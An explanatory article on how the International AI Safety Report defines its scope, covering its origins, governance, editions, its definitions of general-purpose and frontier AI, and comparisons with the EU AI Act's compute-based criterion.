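# Why the International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose and frontier AI

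## What is the International AI Safety Report, and which AI does it cover?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Independent researchers write it for policymakers. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work, and about thirty governments nominate experts to advise him. Three editions have appeared, in May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026. All three cover only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and concentrate on the most capable systems. They exclude programs that only rank posts in a feed or only score loan applicants.

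### Origins and mandate

The report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty nations agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", roughly the most capable AI of the day, through an independent international report. The UK, as host, then commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page that accompanied the second of the three editions. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, that the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that periodically reviews climate science.

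The report's working rules date from February 2024 and appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures. The writers must synthesise existing literature, state where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree. Because the field moves quickly, the writers may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed.

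The same rules require neutrality on policy and forbid policy recommendations, which Bengio says he was asked to avoid. In practice, a finding can be hard to distinguish from a recommendation. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that several layers of safeguards make risk management more robust than any single layer, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development wrote that the report "recommends" this approach.

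### Who writes it and who advises

Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has ultimate responsibility for the text. The 2026 edition lists a writing team of over 30 people (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French computing research institute. The senior advisers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

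Governments take part most directly through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates a member, as do the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Some nominees are academics and others are officials. In January 2025, Canada's member was its chief science adviser, and the American member worked at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 list names 29 countries and does not include the United States.

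The panel is advisory. The UK government's rules for the first report required it to meet at least twice during the writing and comment on drafts. If members could not agree on a point, Bengio decided it, and a member who still dissented could ask for a footnote or an appendix entry. Members also agree to promote the findings in their own countries, but sitting on the panel does not mean they endorse any particular policy.

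The report's administration is handled by a secretariat in the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The secretariat includes staff from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. It manages the recruitment of writers, convenes the panel, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises Bengio on whom to appoint and how to make the text useful to policymakers. The UK government has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home.

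Outside specialists first review early drafts of the parts they know about. The panel, the senior advisers, and a number of companies and civil society organisations then review a consolidated draft. The companies that reviewed the 2026 edition include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop some of the systems it discusses. The writers choose which comments to adopt, and the UK government says that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition.

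### The editions so far

| Edition | Published | Experts involved | Summit it was written for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| 2025 report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | Paris, February 2025 |
| 2026 report | 3 February 2026 | over 100 | India, February 2026 |

The official numbering differs slightly from the table because the interim report, Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, counts as a preliminary version. The first full report is then Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, and the 2026 edition is the second. The expert numbers include advisers as well as authors. Of the people behind the interim report, 32 were panel nominees, 26 were senior advisers, and fewer than twenty had other roles.

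Every edition covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses, and methods for reducing them. The editions group the risks into three categories. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, come from wide deployment across society. The editions mostly assess research published by others, though the 2026 edition also includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios developed with the OECD.

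An annual report on a fast-moving technology goes out of date quickly. The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, that were well ahead of anything the text described. Bengio added a note at the front warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since then.

Two shorter "Key Updates" appeared between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, came out on 15 October 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, *First key update*, 2025). The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November (Australia's Department of Industry, *Second key update*, 2025). As of early October 2026, the chair's office does not appear to have announced another update or a date for the next edition. Bengio has meanwhile become co-chair of a separate UN scientific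 panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

### Models, systems, narrow and general-purpose AI

The report's coverage depends on a few terms that everyday speech tends to run together.

An *AI model* is a program that developers train rather than write out rule by rule. They build a network of simple connected units and show it a very large number of examples. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong, until the network has picked up patterns in the data. The trained network behind a chatbot is a model.

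An *AI system* combines one or more models with other components to make something people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model with a chat window, filters, and tools such as web search. The same model can be part of many different systems.

*Narrow AI* is AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones. For example, a chess program on a phone may be able to beat every human player, but it cannot draft a letter.

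*General-purpose AI* can perform a wide variety of tasks, or developers can adapt it to do so. The chatbot that explains a clause in a lease will also write a spreadsheet formula and suggest a recipe. (How wide the variety has to be is a harder question, especially for AI that does many tasks within one scientific field.)

A general-purpose AI system can still be bad at some tasks. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the same systems that answer expert-level science questions can fail to count the objects in a picture. A product with a single job can also be built on general-purpose AI. For example, an insurer might adapt a general-purpose language model to answer only customers' questions about their policies. The model is still general-purpose, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions such adaptations to particular domains when describing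 its scope.

### Two limits

Two separate limits determine what the International AI Safety Report covers. The "general-purpose limit" restricts it to general-purpose AI. The "frontier limit" focuses it on the most capable systems and, in the 2026 edition, on the risks that arise with them.

The report covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes narrow AI, however powerful or harmful. The 2025 edition states that narrow AI "can pose significant risks" even though the report does not cover it. Bengio says the report focuses on general-purpose AI because it has advanced particularly fast and researchers have studied and understood its risks less.

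The frontier limit narrows the scope further. In the 2025 edition, it mostly determined which systems to examine: the most advanced general-purpose AI at the time of writing, and future systems that might be even more capable. A small, old chatbot is general-purpose AI, but the analysis did not focus on it. In the 2026 edition, the limit also determines which harms to examine. Bengio and colleagues focus on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They note that this makes the report narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

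A subject can fall outside the report because it involves narrow AI or because it is not among the emerging risks the report now focuses on. For example, an algorithm that a welfare office uses only to flag suspected fraud is narrow AI, which no edition has had in scope. A complaint that a leading chatbot learned from copyrighted novels involves a general-purpose system as capable as any, and the 2025 edition had a section on copyright, but the report dropped the topic when it turned to emerging risks. A critic who wants the welfare algorithm included therefore has to argue against the general-purpose limit, while one who wants copyright back could ask only for the broader range of harms that the 2025 edition covered.

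Bengio and colleagues list general-purpose AI under "scope" and emerging risks under "focus", though they also describe the new focus as a narrowing of scope. The two words still roughly indicate how strict each limit is. The report covers only general-purpose AI, and within that subject it focuses on the frontier.

### Who set the limits

Every edition states that the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content, though the report's scope appears not to have been entirely their decision.

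Under the UK government's 2024 rules, Bengio makes the final decision on scope, content and the choice of writers, and the panel advises him. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for its later comments on the full draft, but he did not say what the members had proposed. IISD still lists shaping the scope among the panel's tasks for the 2026 edition, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution to that edition as technical feedback only.

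These accounts are reasonably consistent if advising on the scope is different from controlling the text. Governments chose the broad subject at Bletchley. Their nominees helped to shape the scope of the first publication, though Bengio made the decision, and the writers were free to reach their own conclusions within that scope. The promise of full discretion is therefore good evidence that governments did not dictate the findings, but weaker evidence that the choice of which AI to study was purely scientific.

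The mandate did not clearly require the report to cover only AI that is both general-purpose and frontier. The nations at Bletchley wanted a report on frontier AI, and the rules of February 2024 refer to "advanced AI systems". Neither phrase obviously excludes a very capable narrow system. The writers limited the interim report of May 2024 to general-purpose AI. They presented this as a restriction on "this first publication", but have kept it in both editions since. Bengio and colleagues tightened the frontier limit for the 2026 edition after what the foreword calls "extensive consultation", partly to complement the work of the UN panel.

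## How does the report decide that an AI system is general-purpose?

The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, so it needs a way to tell which systems qualify. Its fullest definition, in the introduction to the 2025 edition, classifies the model first and then the system that developers build around it. Most familiar products are easy to classify this way, but models that do many related things are harder, because the definition includes no minimum number of tasks and no measure of how different the tasks must be.

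### The 2025 test, step by step

The International AI Safety Report counts a model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or be adapted to perform them. A model can therefore qualify before anyone has prepared it for a particular job. Developers usually start by training a "base model" on a huge and varied body of data, which gives it general background knowledge, and then refine it for specific uses.

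Adapting a model can mean *fine-tuning* it, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples than the original one. It can also mean connecting the model to other software in a larger system, or *prompt engineering*, which is wording the model's instructions to get the desired behaviour.

Under the definition, a general-purpose model remains general-purpose even after developers adapt it mainly to a narrower set of tasks, as with the insurer's customer-service model. Bengio gives no argument for this rule, but a reasonable one is that a fine-tuned model probably keeps much of what it learned in its original training, so it may also keep the original's faults, such as a tendency to make things up.

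The last step is to classify the system. An AI system is general-purpose if developers built it on a general-purpose model, even if the finished product does only one thing for its users.

A model can count as general-purpose even if it handles only one *modality*, meaning one kind of data, such as text, images or speech. For example, a text-only model can qualify if it does enough different things with text. The tasks can also all belong to a single field. Bengio includes AI that performs "sufficiently distinct tasks within a specific domain such as structural biology", which is the study of the shapes of biological molecules.

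Bengio adds that narrow AI, which performs only a few tasks, also captures only a limited body of knowledge. He also distinguishes general-purpose AI from *artificial general intelligence*, a possible future AI that would match or surpass people at almost all mental tasks. General-purpose AI can be much less capable than that, and several of today's products already qualify.

### How the wording changed between editions

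The interim report of May 2024 has the same test for models but a slightly different rule for systems. It counts a system as general-purpose if the system uses either a general-purpose model or "a specialised model that was derived from a general-purpose model". The 2025 edition has much the same result because it still calls the adapted model general-purpose. The two versions agree for most products, although "derived from" could cover more than "adapted".

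Both editions count an AI system as general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks within one field. The interim report uses structural biology as its example, and the 2025 edition adds the condition that the tasks be "sufficiently distinct". However, the 2025 glossary describes general-purpose AI as systems designed for a wide range of tasks "across various domains". A model that works only on biological molecules would probably not fit that description. Yet in the same edition Bengio names AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of such molecules, as an example of advanced general-purpose AI alongside the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

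The 2026 edition sharpens this tension. Its introduction does not set out the test in steps, and the statement of scope refers to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks "across different contexts". In the summary box that opens the first chapter, and again in the glossary, Bengio and colleagues contrast general-purpose AI with AI "specialised for one specific function or domain". The matching sentence in the 2025 edition's first chapter ended at "function". Read literally, the added words "or domain" exclude a model that can do many different tasks in biology but none outside it.

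However, the same chapter's table of general-purpose AI types has a row for models that predict biomolecular structures, which lists AlphaFold 3, Amplify, CellFM and Evo 2. The other rows cover language systems, image generators, video generators, robotics and navigation systems, and AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little human oversight.

Bengio and colleagues explain in a note under the table that the biology row includes models that predict structural information for diverse classes of molecules because people can adapt those models to a variety of tasks. For instance, a model trained to predict protein structures can also help predict how proteins interact and where small molecules will bind to them. Researchers can use it to design cyclic peptides too, which are short, ring-shaped chains of amino acids.

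This explanation fits the 2025 test for models, but it does not account for the word "domain", since every task in the note belongs to molecular biology. Reading "domain" very narrowly could reconcile the two passages, because a model that handles a single class of molecule would be specialised for a domain, while one that handles many classes would not. The row's label gives this reading some support, since it changed from "predictors of biomolecular structures" in 2025 to predictors of "diverse classes" of them in 2026. The glossary may also be a loose summary that nobody meant as a change of scope.

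The table is probably a better guide than the glossary to how the report classifies AI systems, because it covers this kind of model directly and includes a reason, whereas the glossary entry is one general sentence. A strict rule excluding single-domain models would also cast doubt on the robotics row, since moving physical objects is arguably a domain too. The classification depends only on the variety of tasks a model can perform, so it doesn't indicate how dangerous biological models are.

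### Six cases

The table below applies the 2025 test to six examples. The editions do not classify the screeners or the car by name, so those verdicts come from applying the definition to imagined products.

| Example | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot such as ChatGPT | The underlying model performs a wide variety of tasks | General-purpose |
| A CV screener built on a language model | The adaptation rule | General-purpose |
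| A CV screener trained only on past hires | The model performs one task, and adaptation would not give it a wide variety | Narrow |
| A chess engine | The model performs one task, and the glossaries use chess as an example of narrow AI | Narrow |
| A robot-control model | The variety of physical tasks it can perform or learn | General-purpose if the variety is wide |
| A driverless car | The model that the manufacturer built it on | Either |

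Whether a chatbot is general-purpose depends on the model behind it. ChatGPT qualifies because its models can write, translate, program and answer questions. A bank's chatbot that only offers scripted answers from a fixed menu would not qualify, because it has no such model.

Whether a product counts as general-purpose depends largely on how developers build it. For example, one company might instruct a large language model to score job applications from one to ten, and block every other use. Another might train a small model from scratch on its own records of past applicants and whom it hired. The first product is a general-purpose AI system and the second is a narrow one, even though both take in a CV and return a number.

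The test classifies AI systems by their technology, and the same harm can come from a narrow system or a general-purpose one. The 2025 edition lists biased hiring decisions among the harms that narrow AI can lead to, but a hiring screener built on a language model could plausibly make biased decisions too. A rejected applicant would have no obvious way of knowing which kind of screener was responsible.

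The definition of fine-tuning largely rules out calling the model trained on past hires adaptable just because its owner could retrain it to do something else. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal and uses a dataset much smaller than the original. Turning a CV scorer into a translator would take far more data than its developers used the first time, so they would in effect be training a new model.

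A harder problem is *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" model. A company could have a large language model score a million CVs and then train a small student to reproduce the scores. The student can only score CVs, so taken alone it fails the test for general-purpose models. It is unclear whether it inherits the teacher's general-purpose status. It seems to be "derived from" a general-purpose model, which would bring a system built on it within the interim report's rule, but distillation is not among the kinds of adaptation that the 2025 definition describes.

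It is also unclear whether systems that combine general-purpose and narrow models count as general-purpose. For example, a company might use a language model to pull job titles and dates out of each CV, and a small narrow model to do the scoring. The 2025 rule covers any system "based on" a general-purpose model, but it sets no minimum for how large a part that model has to play.

A chess engine is narrow however well it plays, because the test measures the variety of tasks a system can do. A program that also played draughts and Go would probably still be narrow, since these could count as "a few very similar tasks". But if developers fine-tuned a large language model to play only chess, it would still count as general-purpose under the adaptation rule, even if it played exactly as well as the chess engine.

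Whether a robot-control model is general-purpose depends on what it can be made to do. A model that guides one factory arm through one weld is narrow. The 2025 edition lists two robotics models, PaLM-E and Octo, as general-purpose, and the 2026 table adds others, including Gemini Robotics and OpenVLA. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how people count tasks. A model that can fold towels, open drawers and stack cups could be described as performing three tasks or a single task, moving household objects.

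The robotics examples also show that a model can count as general-purpose without being good at its tasks. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that most experts agree that general-purpose AI cannot yet perform useful robotic tasks such as household work, but they still class robotics models as general-purpose. These models qualify because of the range of tasks they can attempt or learn.

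**The driverless car** is the least settled of the six. Bengio includes car crashes among the harms that narrow AI can lead to, so the report seems to treat at least some driving software as narrow. That makes sense if driving is one task, getting a car safely from one place to another. But driving also involves reading signs, predicting what pedestrians will do, planning a route and parking, which someone could reasonably call separate tasks. The 2026 table has a category for "robotics and navigation systems", but it is unclear whether that includes cars.

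An AI system can count as general-purpose because of the model it was built from, regardless of how many tasks it performs. If a manufacturer took a general-purpose model that interprets images and text and fine-tuned it to drive, the car would be a general-purpose AI system under the adaptation rule. If the manufacturer instead trained a model only on driving data, the car would be narrow unless driving itself involves a wide enough variety of tasks. Classifying driverless cars as a group therefore requires knowing how their makers built them.

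### Why the lack of a number matters

The definitions leave a gap between narrow and general-purpose AI. A model that performs five moderately different tasks, for example, fits neither definition well. The 2026 edition makes the threshold for general-purpose AI slightly less clear still, because its glossary requires only "a variety of tasks", while the scope statement and the executive summary require a wide variety.

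A minimum number of tasks would not fix this unless people also agreed on what counts as one task. The note on biology treats predicting a protein's structure and predicting where a molecule binds to it as different tasks. By the same logic, a software vendor could claim that scoring CVs for nurses, engineers and lorry drivers is three tasks. Most people would reject this claim because the scoring work is so alike in each case, but the definition provides no scale for judging similarity.

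The word "adapted" adds another uncertainty because people do not always know at release what a model can do. Bengio notes in the interim report that researchers and users have often found new ways to draw out a model's abilities after release. Someone could discover that a supposedly narrow model adapts well to many other tasks, which would change its classification even if the model had not changed.

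These problems are tolerable in a scientific review. The report's classification of a model does not change any company's legal duties, and most of the report covers systems that are clearly general-purpose, such as leading chatbots and AI agents. A definition without a numerical threshold also does not need revising each time developers train larger models.

As a result, readers cannot always predict or check how the report will classify a borderline model. The clearest example is the biology row, whose models would be excluded by a reader who had only the 2026 glossary but included by one who had only the 2025 introduction. Classification involves a good deal of discretion, and a critic who thinks a model has been misplaced can cite examples but not a measurement.

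### The EU's definition and its compute criterion

The European Union faced the same problem when it wrote its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. A vague boundary has greater consequences in a law. The Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, so a company has to know whether its model is general-purpose. For example, these companies must document how they developed a model and publish a summary of its training data.

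According to Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the definition of general-purpose models should rest on their "key functional characteristics". Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and is suitable for use in a variety of other systems, regardless of how a company puts it on the market. Models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release are exempt.

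The EU AI Act's definition is close to the report's, and the report's 2025 edition describes large generative models in almost the same words as a recital of the Act. One difference is that the Act requires a model to perform tasks "competently". A robotics model that attempts many tasks and does most of them badly could be general-purpose under the report's definition, but it would have trouble meeting the Act's.

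Article 3(63) gives no number either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) acknowledge that the article lacks specific criteria that companies can apply. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list every task a model must be able to perform, so it chose two features that are easier to check: the amount of computation used to train the model and the kind of output the model generates.

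Developers measure training computation, or *compute*, in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic calculations. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (a hundred thousand billion billion operations) and it can either generate written or spoken language or turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text.

Compute is useful to the Commission because it combines the size of a model with the amount of training data. Size is the number of *parameters*, the values that a model learns in training. Compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a model with ten times as many parameters as another, trained on a tenth of the data, needs about the same compute. A single compute threshold can cover both models, whereas separate limits on size and data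 would treat them differently.

The Commission considers the type of output because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output supports such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but the Commission includes those that work from text because they can produce many different kinds of picture or film.

Developers use roughly 10²³ FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. This matches another recital in the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on enough data, should count as significantly general. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission based the figure on eight reference models. They had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³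 FLOP to train, so at least one fell below the final threshold.

An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that several of the original reference models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. That is a sensible reason for a law aimed at commercial products, but it isn't evidence of how many tasks a model of a given size can perform. The threshold therefore partly reflects a decision about whom to regulate.

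It still covers many models. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and allows exceptions to the threshold. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it falls below.

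Most of the Commission's own examples of models that fail are large ones. It imagines a series of specialised models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

- Models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images or fill in damaged parts of images meet the criterion on paper. They fail because each performs only a narrow set of tasks.
- Models that generate music from text prompts, or generate sound effects, fail for the same reason, even though they can produce some speech or singing.
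- Models that play chess or video games, or that simulate the weather or other physical systems, do not produce the right kind of output. Their narrow range of tasks confirms the result.

The Commission also gives the example of a small language model that meets neither the compute nor the versatility criterion, because it was trained with 10²² FLOP and cannot perform a wide range of tasks.

These examples help with models that obviously do one thing. For a model that is neither clearly versatile nor clearly limited, the Commission returns to the idea of "significant generality". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that this term is still undefined. Most companies can use the compute threshold to see quickly where they probably stand, but in a disputed case somebody still has to judge how varied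 the model's tasks are. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A July 2026 entry in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still listed them as the Commission's guidance on the subject.

The EU's approach and the report's would sometimes classify the same model differently. A model that outputs only the structures of molecules does not generate language, images or video, so the Commission would presume that it is not general-purpose, however much compute its developers used. The rules would apply to its provider only if the model proved exceptionally versatile. The report, however, includes such models in its table. The same difference would arise for a robot-control model that outputs only movements. The classifications would probably also differ for music models, since the interim report lists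 music among the kinds of data for which general-purpose models exist.

The report also differs from the European Commission's *General FAQ* on adapted models. Under the FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company that fine-tunes a language model to score CVs would rarely use that much, so the original developer would normally keep the duties attached to the model. Under the report's definition, the finished CV screener is a general-purpose AI system however little compute the company used to adapt it.

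## What does "frontier" mean, and how does it narrow the report further?

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. The International AI Safety Report uses the term in this sense, so a model can be general-purpose and still receive little attention because better models exist. The governments that requested the report in 2023 also counted some dangerous narrow AI as frontier AI. The report later left out narrow AI, and in 2026 it began using the frontier to choose which harms to cover as well as which systems.

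### Where the term came from

The summit at Bletchley Park took much of its focus from "Frontier AI Regulation", a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. Its authors included researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, according to *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows. "Frontier AI Regulation" used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable foundation models whose abilities might be dangerous enough to put the public at severe risk. Developers train a *foundation model* on broad data at large scale so that people can adapt it to many tasks, which makes it roughly the same as a general-purpose model.

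Under this definition, a frontier model has to be both general and potentially dangerous. The paper's examples of danger included helping non-experts to design biochemical weapons and running mass disinformation campaigns with very little effort. A narrow model could not be frontier AI, however dangerous it was. Bristows gives the example of a model designed specifically to optimise toxicity.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set out the summit's scope, then replaced the danger condition with a comparison. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Applying this definition requires comparing a model with its rivals, but doesn't require establishing that it is dangerous. The result can change whenever a developer releases a better model.

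The officials still used danger to decide what the summit would discuss. They expected the most dangerous capabilities to be at the frontier of general-purpose AI and, in some cases, in specific narrow systems. They said they included the narrow systems because nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest AI of the future would be, and because general-purpose AI might use narrow AI as a tool. For example, a chatbot that knows a lot of chemistry might be more dangerous if it could also run a specialised program for designing molecules.

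The officials planned to focus on the risks of deliberate misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks, and of loss of control over advanced systems. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, so that the summit would not duplicate existing work.

A diagram in *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper written for the summit, shows the same scope for the summit. It includes cutting-edge language models and dangerous narrow AI, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes low-risk narrow systems and "sub-frontier foundation models", meaning general models less capable than the best.

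However, the discussion paper covers only general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes powerful narrow systems "like AlphaGo, AlphaFold or DALL·E 3". The summit's evidence review was therefore already narrower than the summit's agenda. The terms were also unsettled, because British officials classed DALL·E 3, an image generator, as narrow, while all three editions of the International AI Safety Report list it as general-purpose.

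### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

The governments at the summit adopted their own definition on 1 November 2023 in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models "as well as relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Under this definition, the AI must also match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day.

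The Declaration went slightly further than the British scope paper by including dangerous narrow AI in the frontier rather than listing it alongside.

But the clause probably covers very few narrow systems. The governments did not explain "relevant" or "specific", and the condition about matching the most advanced models seems to apply to narrow AI too. That condition is hard to apply because a program that designs proteins and a chatbot that writes essays have no common abilities to compare. Perhaps the governments meant the most advanced systems of each kind. They also wrote that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, which suggests the sort of narrow AI they had in mind.

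A critic who wants the report to cover specialised biological tools can therefore find some support in the Declaration. The clause is much less useful to a critic who wants the report to cover a welfare office's fraud detector, which can do harm without being advanced. That critic could better cite an earlier passage, in which the governments acknowledge that AI poses significant risks in areas of daily life such as housing, employment, health and justice, and call issues such as fairness, privacy and human rights "critically important". But this passage is about AI in general, and the plan for a shared scientific understanding of risks is part of the agenda on frontier AI.

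The UK commissioned the report the next day. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit's chair announced a review of research on "frontier AI models" with a "narrowly defined scope", and did not mention narrow AI. The review included some narrow systems if "frontier AI" had the meaning that the governments had agreed the day before, but not if it had the usual British meaning.

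The wider reading has some support. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the government credited the Declaration with "an initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI". One might expect a report commissioned under the Declaration to start from that understanding.

### How narrow AI dropped out

The working rules of February 2024 left the choice of which AI systems to cover to Bengio, and the UK government required only that reports be comprehensive about the systems he chose.

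The interim report of May 2024, the first edition, excludes narrow AI. Bengio said the report focused on advanced general-purpose AI partly because the team had limited time, about six months between the summit and publication. He also cited the technology's rapid progress and less-studied risks.

The 2025 edition has almost the same paragraph, but Bengio dropped the shortage of time as a reason, kept the other two, and added that the scope of any future reports was undecided. In both editions he wrote that evidence about the risks of narrow AI appears throughout the text, so narrow AI was excluded only as a subject in its own right.

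In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explain their focus on the frontier by quoting the Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". They add that these include risks from misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity. The quotation ends just before the governments' definition of the frontier, so a reader who has not seen the original would not learn that it included some narrow AI.

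The shortened quotation is accurate, and it appears in a passage about which risks to cover, not in an argument against covering narrow AI. The shortening still matters because the 2026 edition covers only the frontier of general-purpose AI, and the Declaration supports that choice less than the quotation suggests.

The clause is in the Declaration of 1 November 2023 but not in the commissioning statement of 2 November, and the interim report's scope is incompatible with it. The documents are less clear about why it disappeared. The short time available for the interim report is a reason for concentrating on general-purpose AI, but none of the three editions' statements of scope mentions the clause or explains a departure from it.

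### A minimum that keeps rising

The first two editions also set a minimum level of capability within general-purpose AI. Bengio focused on AI that is "at least as capable as today's most advanced general-purpose AI". Taken literally, this would include only the best model and any that later surpassed it.

The examples suggest that Bengio meant a leading group. The interim report names GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. Eight months later, the 2025 edition names GPT-4o, AlphaFold 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Elsewhere in the same introduction, he counts the older GPT-4 among the most powerful language models, so the minimum was evidently approximate.

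It is unclear how anyone would decide whether AlphaFold 3 is "at least as capable" as GPT-4o, because AlphaFold 3 works only on molecules and GPT-4o is a general chatbot model. This minimum makes more sense if it means being among the best models of a particular kind.

However "frontier" is defined, the capability needed to qualify rises quickly. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. An agent that only matched the best of the previous year would be limited to tasks about a third as long, or shorter.

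Reaching the frontier has also become more expensive. In 2023, the UK government estimated that developing the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds. The 2026 edition puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

The January 2025 edition named GPT-4o as an example of the most advanced AI, although o3 had already outperformed it on several difficult tests. The 2026 edition's table of general-purpose AI lists GPT-5 but not GPT-4o. GPT-4o is still general-purpose AI, since it can do everything it could do before, but under the 2025 wording it would now fall below the minimum.

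A strict minimum would be a poor guide to risk because a model can still cause harm after a competitor overtakes it, and some people will keep using it. This is especially true of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the models where nobody monitors them.

Open-weight models are also less than a year behind the leaders, according to *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, an announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP in late 2025. A dangerous ability that only frontier models have when one edition is published could therefore be available in a downloadable model by about the time of the next. If the report covered only the best models, it would miss the point at which an ability becomes hardest to control.

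In practice, the report has not applied the minimum so strictly. The 2025 edition discusses "medium-capability" general-purpose AI that runs on smartphones, which can protect privacy by keeping personal data on the device. Both the 2025 and 2026 editions also have a section on open-weight models.

A strict minimum is also almost impossible to keep because research takes time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects on society is slow to collect. Many of the studies available to the writers will therefore concern models that were at the frontier a year or two earlier, and a review that excluded every model below the current best would have little evidence to use.

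Another way to define the frontier is by how a model compared with others when it came out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* appears to use this definition. It covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025 that represent the frontier of capability. The institute also tests open-source models where they are relevant. Under this definition, GPT-4o could remain a frontier model, and researchers could follow what happens to it as it ages.

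The European Commission's compute criterion is stable for a different reason. A model trained with more than 10²³ operations stays above that threshold no matter how capable later models are. The drawback is that the number of models above the threshold keeps growing, whereas the report's minimum rises as models improve, which keeps the group small.

Older and open-weight models are still within the report's scope because they are general-purpose, but the writers have less reason to discuss them. They are most likely to miss harms that depend on a model being weak or old. For example, if a hospital kept using an outdated chatbot that gave patients bad advice, a review of the best current models might not reveal the problem.

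### From frontier systems to emerging risks

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the range of harms to "emerging risks". Bengio mentions consultation in the foreword but does not name anyone the team consulted.

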